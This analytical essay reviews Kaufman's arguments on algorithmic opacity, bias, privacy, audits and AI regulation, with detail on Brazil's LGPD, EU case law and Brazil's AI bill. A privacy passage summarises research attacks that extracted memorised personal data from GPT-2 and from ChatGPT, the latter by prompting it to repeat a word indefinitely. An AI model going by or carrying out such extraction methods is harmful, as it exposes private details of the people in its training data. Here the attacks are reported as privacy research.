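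Aristotle thought that ignorance is no excuse when people have brought it on themselves, and he mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk. A bank knows before it installs a network that it will not be able to explain individual decisions, so it can be responsible for installing the network anyway, for how well it tested it, and for what it does when an applicant objects. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anybody knew how it worked, and they could still justify prescribing it by its results.

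But results justify a policy without explaining an individual decision to the person it affects. If a bank tells a woman refused a loan that its network is right 90% of the time, she still doesn't know whether her case is among the other 10%. Someone can be accountable for an unexplained decision by taking the blame and paying for the damage. Coeckelbergh's demand that those affected receive reasons is harder to meet, and Kaufman is right to question him about it.

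### A refused loan under the LGPD

Imagine a woman in São Paulo who applies for a loan online. A network gives her a score of 470, below the lender's threshold of 500, and the website rejects her application within seconds, without any employee having looked at it.

Her main protection is article 20 of the LGPD, which gives people a right to request review of decisions that affect their interests and are made solely by automated processing of personal data (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018, official text with later amendments). The article explicitly mentions credit profiles. If she asks, the lender must give her clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy (paragraph 1).

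Explaining the "criteria and procedures" behind a decision takes less than a full account of the network. The lender can tell her which facts it used, where it got them, what threshold it set and how it tested the model, without understanding the model's weights. Even before the LGPD took effect, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had held that consumers may ask what personal information went into a credit score and where it came from. If the lender has confused her with a debtor of the same name, this information may be enough to overturn the refusal, and article 18 gives her the right to have the data corrected. A court might read "criteria" more strictly, to mean how the model weighed those facts in her case, and opacity is a barrier to compliance only on that reading.

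The lender may refuse by claiming that its criteria are a trade secret. Kaufman and colleagues complain that the LGPD puts business secrets ahead of the right to an explanation, and that secrecy prevents citizens from questioning the decision. They base this criticism on paragraph 1 and do not discuss paragraph 2. Under paragraph 2, when a company withholds the information as secret, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination, although the applicant still does not see the criteria.

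This partly answers their complaint. The ANPD may carry out an audit but is not required to, and paragraph 2 covers discrimination, not ordinary error. A company that replies with generalities has not openly refused, so paragraph 2 may never apply to it. Article 55-J gives the ANPD a broader power to audit as part of enforcement, with due regard for trade secrets. A company that breaches the law can be fined up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infraction.

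The applicant may also ask for a review, but the law no longer requires a human to do it. A provisional measure removed that requirement from the original 2018 text in December of that year, and when Congress tried to restore it as a new paragraph 3, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. The Presidência da República objected in *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* that human review of every automated decision would make the business models of many companies, especially startups, unviable and would reduce the supply of credit. The objection overstated what Congress had proposed, since the vetoed paragraph required the authority to consider a company's size and the volume of its data processing when writing the detailed rules. Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. Serpro pointed out in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that another machine may now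 carry out the review. If the lender runs the same network on the same data, the result will again be 470.

Kaufman therefore goes further than Brazilian law in holding that automated predictions should inform human decisions without replacing them. The 2023 article mentions the right to review but does not discuss who conducts the review. That question matters more to the applicant than the network's opacity, because a human reviewer can look at her payslips without knowing what its weights mean.

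If she suspects discrimination, she can turn to article 6, IX, which forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. Kaufman and colleagues explain "unlawful" as contrary to law and "abusive" as involving unjustified prejudice. The word "purposes" may limit this protection, because most of the bias in the previous section was unintended. A lender whose network marks down poor, mostly black districts will reply that its purpose was to predict repayment. The Inter-American Convention against Racism, in force in Brazil since 2022, helps here because it covers apparently neutral practices that put a racial group at a particular disadvantage. The audit power in article 20 also refers to discriminatory "aspects" rather than purposes.

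The LGPD protects her better than it would protect many of the people in Kaufman's other cases. Article 4 excludes data that the state processes only for public security or for the investigation and prosecution of crimes, and leaves such processing to a separate law. A man whom the police stop because of a false face match therefore cannot rely on article 20, and a defendant scored by a Brazilian version of COMPAS probably could not either. Kaufman and colleagues discuss police surveillance and the LGPD in the same paper but do not mention this gap.

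If the network's errors cause harm, the law on damages fits Kaufman's view of responsibility fairly well. Article 42 obliges a company to repair the damage it causes by violating data protection law, and allows a judge to shift the burden of proof to the company when the victim would find it too hard to prove her case. Article 6, X requires companies to demonstrate that their protective measures work, and neither rule depends on anyone being able to explain the network.

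### What European law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) served as a model for the LGPD, but the two laws treat automated decisions differently. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions. When the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, the GDPR also guarantees human intervention. Maranhão, a legal scholar at the University of São Paulo, and a co-author attribute the differences to how Brazil's legislators formulated the right to review.

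In 2023 Kaufman and colleagues wrote that the GDPR's articles contain no express right to an explanation and that one is mentioned only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. Many lawyers read the GDPR that way at the time, and the article's bibliography includes a well-known paper arguing that no such right existed. However, article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court held that this right includes an explanation.

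The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), resembles the loan example. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

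A lender can do this even with a deep neural network, using a program such as Google's What-If Tool. If the applicant in São Paulo had earned 1,000 reais more a month, her score might have been 505, and the website would have accepted her. Kaufman's 2021 objection to Coeckelbergh, that the complexity of neural networks undermines his analogy with the GDPR, therefore does not hold for the kind of explanation the court has in mind.

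Such explanations can mislead even when they are true. If a postcode in the next district would also have raised her score to 510, the lender could tell her about the income and leave out the postcode, and she would believe that her income had simply been too low. One applicant's file also cannot show whether the network treats whole groups differently. Checking that requires running the network on many applicants, as an ANPD audit could.

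Kaufman and colleagues also wrote that the GDPR, unlike the LGPD, puts algorithmic transparency above trade secrets. The court's ruling is more balanced. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. Kaufman and colleagues were right that European law protects the applicant better here, because article 20 of the Brazilian law lets the regulator look for discrimination but does not provide for it to give the applicant the criteria.

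In December 2023, the EU court had ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot easily avoid the rules by having an employee confirm the result. The LGPD's rules on automated decisions cover those made "solely" by automated means, and the text leaves open whether they still apply when an employee confirms the result.

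The ANPD could settle some of these questions by regulation. In a technical note on its public consultation, the ANPD (2025) listed AI as item 7 of its agenda for 2025 and 2026 and acknowledged its legal duty to regulate article 20. A law of February 2026 made the authority a full regulatory agency with administrative and financial autonomy, which should help it carry out audits that require technical staff.

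### Privacy and what models remember

Kaufman and colleagues think the threat to privacy comes mainly from the data, and their examples fit this view. They discuss the American surveillance programme Stellar Wind and devices that collect data on or inside the body, such as smartwatches, remotely monitored pacemakers and pills with sensors. In each case the danger begins when somebody collects the data, however they later analyse it.

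The ANPD's best-known action on AI also concerned the source of data. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts on Facebook and Instagram to train its AI models or pay a fine of 50,000 reais a day. The agency objected that users had too little information, that opting out was too difficult and that the posts included data about children. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude minors' accounts for the time being.

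But the technique also creates new dangers. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the language model GPT-2 had memorised parts of its training text. They had the model generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages it might have memorised, and confirmed that 604 reproduced training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document, and larger models memorised more. In 2023 a related team extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200, mainly by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

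Memorisation makes it hard to delete personal data as the LGPD requires, even when a company has collected the data carefully. Article 18 lets people have certain data deleted, including data that a company processed with their consent. A company can delete a woman's record from its dataset, but the weights of a model it has already trained may still contain her phone number. The sure way to remove the number is to retrain the model without her record, which is very expensive for a large model.

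A neural network can also infer personal information that people haven't disclosed. The 2023 article's bibliography lists a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who reported that a network guessed sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than people did. Critics attributed much of the network's accuracy to how people groomed themselves and posed. Even a wrong guess can harm someone, though, and article 11 of the LGPD extends the rules on sensitive data to processing that reveals such data and may cause harm.

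The strongest reason to think that the technique matters is that changing it can reduce the risk while the data stay the same. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε and δ are small, training is almost as likely to produce the same model without her record, so an outsider can learn little about her from it. Developers achieve this by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and by adding random noise during training. This makes the model less accurate, especially for groups with few examples. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that a gender classifier trained this way lost accuracy on all faces, but more on dark-skinned ones, so protecting privacy this way may make discrimination worse.

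## From ethical principles to practice

Most published codes of AI ethics include both protecting privacy and reducing discrimination as principles, but offer little guidance to a developer who has to choose between them.

Kaufman argued in 2021 against general principles of this sort on four grounds. They are abstract, and some of them, such as justice and dignity, mean different things in different places. Nobody knows how to express them mathematically. A system that complies at launch can also stop complying as new data come in, so someone would have to monitor it continuously, which she considered unfeasible in practice.

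### The documents she reviews

Kaufman traces the principles to the Conference on Beneficial AI, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The conference produced 23 principles under three headings: research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. She says that several institutes are founded on the essence of these principles, but some of those institutes are older than the principles. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016. Similar sets of principles also existed before Asilomar. A group convened by two British research councils drew up principles of robotics in 2010, and the engineering association IEEE released the first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016.

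Atomium, the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy, organised AI4People, a European forum of more than 50 experts. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, Kaufman mistakenly names the organiser as the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that adopted its own AI principles in 2019. AI4People's scientific committee, led by Luciano Floridi, compared six existing documents and reduced their 47 principles to five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics.

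In October 2018, the world's data protection commissioners met in Brussels and approved a declaration on AI, which Kaufman calls a resolution. Under the declaration, AI systems should be fair, keep to their original purpose, be open to audit and reduce unlawful bias. Developers should document from the start how they expect the systems to affect people.

The last document is a guidebook that Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) published in 2019 for its developers, designers and managers. (Kaufman dates the group to 2010, but Google launched it in 2017.) The guidebook advises teams, for example, to work out whether false positives or false negatives would hurt users more before deciding what the model should optimise. Kaufman finds this kind of practical advice missing from general principles, although nothing obliges a team to follow it.

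### Testing the premises

Some experimental evidence supports the complaint about abstraction. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from their field. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body. Those participants did not answer differently from the others.

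However, abstract principles can be useful to people who write rules. One of the Asilomar principles, which came from a 2017 conference in California, is that an AI system involved in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The 2020 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which Kaufman and colleagues cite as a legal guarantee, requires the same thing in nearly the same words, though its drafters may have taken the wording from somewhere else.

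Kaufman gives no example of a principle whose meaning varies from place to place. The best evidence that meanings vary is probably a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who compared 84 sets of guidelines from around the world. The guidelines shared a few words, such as transparency and fairness, but differed on what those words meant and required. This supports her, though people also disagree about what most constitutional rights mean, and those rights are still applied because there are courts to interpret them, which ethical guidelines lack.

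The mathematical premise has held up least well. The dispute over COMPAS was already evidence against it, and since 2022 developers have been able to train a model on a principle without defining it mathematically.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model reads pairs of answers and judges which one fits the principle better. From these judgements another model learns to give each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

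Pr(A is judged better than B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

An answer that scores 2 points more than another should therefore be preferred about 88% of the time. Further training adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The principle thus influences the weights, although nobody wrote a formula for harm or dignity. Kaufman's 2024 claim that principles must be translated into mathematical language before they can be built into machines was therefore already out of date.

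It is harder to tell whether the model has learned the principle. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older versions of Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped. But when they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it did better on the test but no better on separate audits. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

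So a developer can give a model a principle but can't be sure how the model will behave. The method also works only with models that can process language. A credit network that takes in a list of numbers can't use a written principle. Kaufman's premise still has some force for systems of that kind, which are involved in most of her cases of discrimination.

Her point about new data is correct but needs some unpacking. A network's weights do not change by themselves once the developers have frozen them. Compliance can lapse because the company retrains the network, or because the people it assesses change. Lenders have long watched for the latter with a simple statistic, the population stability index:

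PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of applicants in score band *i* at launch and *a*ᵢ is the share now. If a bank uses two bands and the share in the lower one rises from 20% to 50%, the index is about 0.42, well above the 0.25 at which lenders conventionally investigate. Continuous monitoring is thus feasible for some purposes. But the index measures only how the applicants have changed, not whether the bank treats them unfairly, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This problem is not specific to general principles, because a system can drift out of compliance with a detailed statute just as easily.

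### Self-regulation

The effect of non-binding principles depends largely on whether companies follow them voluntarily. Kaufman observed in 2021 that large technology companies were adopting ethical values to protect their reputations. By 2024 she considered self-regulation to be of "dubious effectiveness", and cited Floridi, who recalled countless meetings in Brussels at which officials and technical experts had favoured leaving the industry to its own codes of conduct. That approach did not work, she explains, because commercial interests tend to win when they conflict with society's.

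Kaufman's most recent example was the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded on 26 July 2023 to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support the use of AI to address social problems. The example is weak evidence because it was three months old when she submitted the article, and she reports no failure by the forum. She could have pointed out that none of the four aims commits a member to act against its commercial interest.

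A later case supports her argument better. In 2018 Google published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the promise. No one outside the company could stop this, because Google had written the rule itself.

### Audits

Kaufman takes from Floridi and Cédric Villani the idea that specialists should audit AI systems to put ethical principles into practice. The auditors would check a system's code and outputs against principles and current rules, tell users how to contest a decision, and help settle who is responsible for harm. Jakob Mökander and Floridi support auditing but listed its constraints in 2021, and Kaufman reproduces their list.

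| Type of constraint | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about ethical principles; values conflict; the side effects of complex systems are hard to quantify; simplified explanations lose information |
| Technical | Systems can be opaque; audits can expose private data; step-by-step compliance checks do not fit fast software development; a test may not predict behaviour in the real world |
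| Economic and social | Audits can burden some sectors or groups more than others; they can discourage innovation; companies can game them; it is unclear what should trigger one; they can reinforce existing power |
| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom; auditors may lack access to information; AI systems cross national borders |

She adds four difficulties of her own. Developers retrain systems on new data, so audits would have to be continuous. Development is fast and decentralised, so regulators can't easily supervise it as they do medicines, which come from a few producers. Algorithms are usually trade secrets. Regulators and legislators also generally lack the expertise.

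These are serious problems, but not all of them are unique to AI. Drug regulators also examine confidential information, and they gained their expertise by hiring experts. The comparison with medicines is also hard to reconcile with Kaufman's 2024 article, where she writes that five American companies control the research, development and implementation of AI in the West. Both descriptions are partly true, since a handful of companies make the most capable models, while any bank or retailer can train a small network of its own.

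Her best example of an audit going wrong is HireVue, an American company that sells AI for assessing job applicants. After repeated accusations of bias, HireVue hired the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticising harmful algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. According to Cozman and Kaufman, the firm found no problems, and the audit gave HireVue's models legitimacy. They follow the journalist Alfred Ng, who objected that without standards for a good audit, the audit might itself be biased. O'Neil declined to give details of the process, and Ng warned that such secrecy can turn an audit into "ethics washing".

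Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit report, wrote in 2021 that it covered only one use of HireVue's product and did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. An honest but narrow audit can still mislead the public if the company describes it as a general clearance.

Cozman and Kaufman are equally doubtful about audits by public authorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had proposed that regulators assess a system's risks before launch and its effects afterwards, using methods such as varying one attribute at a time or creating fake accounts to see how the system responds. Cozman and Kaufman conclude that these proposals are not feasible in practice. But researchers had already used fake accounts successfully. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta reported an experiment in which simulated male users saw Google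 advertisements for a highly paid job-coaching service 1,852 times, and simulated female users only 318 times.

A year after that verdict, Kaufman and colleagues recommended later audits to find discriminatory bias, and in 2024 Kaufman listed auditability among the things society needs. She does not explain the change. The positions are compatible if an audit can find particular faults but cannot certify that a system has none, which is probably the most reasonable view of audits.

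Compulsory audits do not solve everything. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. The law gives employers much discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

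The largest AI companies have since accepted more scrutiny than her account of self-regulation would suggest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements directly address the problem of access that Mökander and Floridi list, and partly address the secrecy that Ng criticised. But the companies still choose the evaluators and set the terms.

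Governments have also begun to put pressure on AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are due to hire auditors before the standards are set. Ng made a similar complaint about HireVue. Neither the audits nor the standards apply to a bank in São Paulo that trains its own credit model.

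### Ethics by design

An audit usually examines a system after it is built. Villani wanted engineers and computer scientists to study ethics as part of their education, so that they would consider a system's social effects while building it. Kaufman calls this ethics by design.

Her example is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which in 2019 began to bring computing and the humanities closer together. Melissa Nobles, then dean of humanities, arts and social sciences, invited professors from all five of its schools to write about the ethics of new technologies. Kaufman welcomes such efforts but expects them to take a long time, because universities have divided knowledge into separate fields since the nineteenth century. She quotes the historian Peter Burke, who describes specialisation as a dike against a flood of information. Few people can now master several fields, so she hopes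 for a "collective polymath", a team that masters them together. Elsewhere she warns that putting people from different fields in one room achieves little unless somebody helps connect their work.

The proposal is sensible, and it would help most with bias that comes from developers' choices, which an audit of the data would miss. A developer with some training in social science might have noticed that medical spending is a poor measure of medical need. But education can't give developers the authority to delay a product when they notice a problem. If companies tend to put commercial interests ahead of their public promises, they will probably also put those interests ahead of their junior employees' ethical concerns.

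### Towards legislation

By 2024 Kaufman had stopped looking for one best remedy and argued that effective protection should combine ethical principles, global guidelines, self-regulation and law. She also included technical standards, and experts agree that no AI regulation will work without them. General principles have a modest place in this combination, since she credits them with making society more aware of the problem.

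Kaufman criticized the European Union's AI Act, which most other countries were watching. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and by November 2022 the draft had received more than 3,000 amendments. She objected that it did not properly define the supply chain, which usually includes several suppliers and users, or make clear whether they shared the obligations. She also argued that it did not adequately distinguish companies that develop language models from those that apply them, and that it left the position of open-source systems unclear.

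The final Act of 2024 addresses much of Kaufman's criticism. It assigns separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. It also has a chapter on general-purpose models and exempts open-source ones from some requirements. Her criticisms were fair when she made them, and the legislators evidently saw the same gaps.

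Brazil took a less orderly route to regulating AI. Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced a first bill in September 2019, the deputy Eduardo Bismarck a second in February 2020, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo a third in March 2021. The Chamber of Deputies passed Bismarck's bill, which consisted largely of principles, by 413 votes to 15 in September 2021. In 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, asked 18 legal experts to draft a replacement for all three, and their text became Bill 2338 on 3 May 2023. Kaufman and colleagues note that it would give people affected by an AI system a right to an explanation.

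In a newspaper column that year, "Regular a IA, mas sem precipitação" ("Regulate AI, but without haste"), Kaufman and Coelho called the bill a starting point that was not yet ready to become law. Kaufman cites the column when she argues that lawmakers and regulators need time and training to understand how AI supply chains work and what each participant should be responsible for.

The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024, and Kaufman then took her objections to the Chamber. She recommended a law based on principles. The agencies that already supervise health insurance, banking, aviation and other sectors would take the lead, and ministries would do so where no agency exists. She opposed a central role for the ANPD, arguing that most uses of AI do not involve personal data. On copyright, she proposed that training on protected works not count as infringement and that the law focus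 on what the models produce.

Kaufman made a well-known case against general principles, but she also asks for a law made of them. The two positions are consistent if her real objection was to principles that no institution had a duty to interpret. A health regulator can decide what fairness requires of a diagnostic system and revise that decision when the technology changes. She identified the drawback of this arrangement in the United States, where dividing responsibility among federal agencies speeds up regulation but makes it uneven. Her argument about the ANPD is less convincing, because although most uses of AI may well involve no personal data, credit scoring, hiring and face recognition all do, and they account for most of the harm described in her articles.

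Kaufman wanted Brazil not to rush its AI law, and the bill has been delayed, though not for her reasons. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 until he had talked to the Senate. *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições* (Bitencourt, 2026) attributed the delay to bad relations between the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, and President Lula. By 1 October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, after the elections, when Caldero (2026) wrote in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that it would require AI developers to pay rights holders, contrary to Kaufman's advice.

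Meanwhile, narrower rules have moved faster. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that companies face a general regulatory vacuum but strict, immediate demands from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. This is roughly what one would expect given Kaufman's preference for specialised bodies. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June a Chamber committee approved a separate consumer bill that provides for audits against algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions. If Congress passes it, the woman refused a loan in São Paulo could demand a human review, which the LGPD no longer guarantees.
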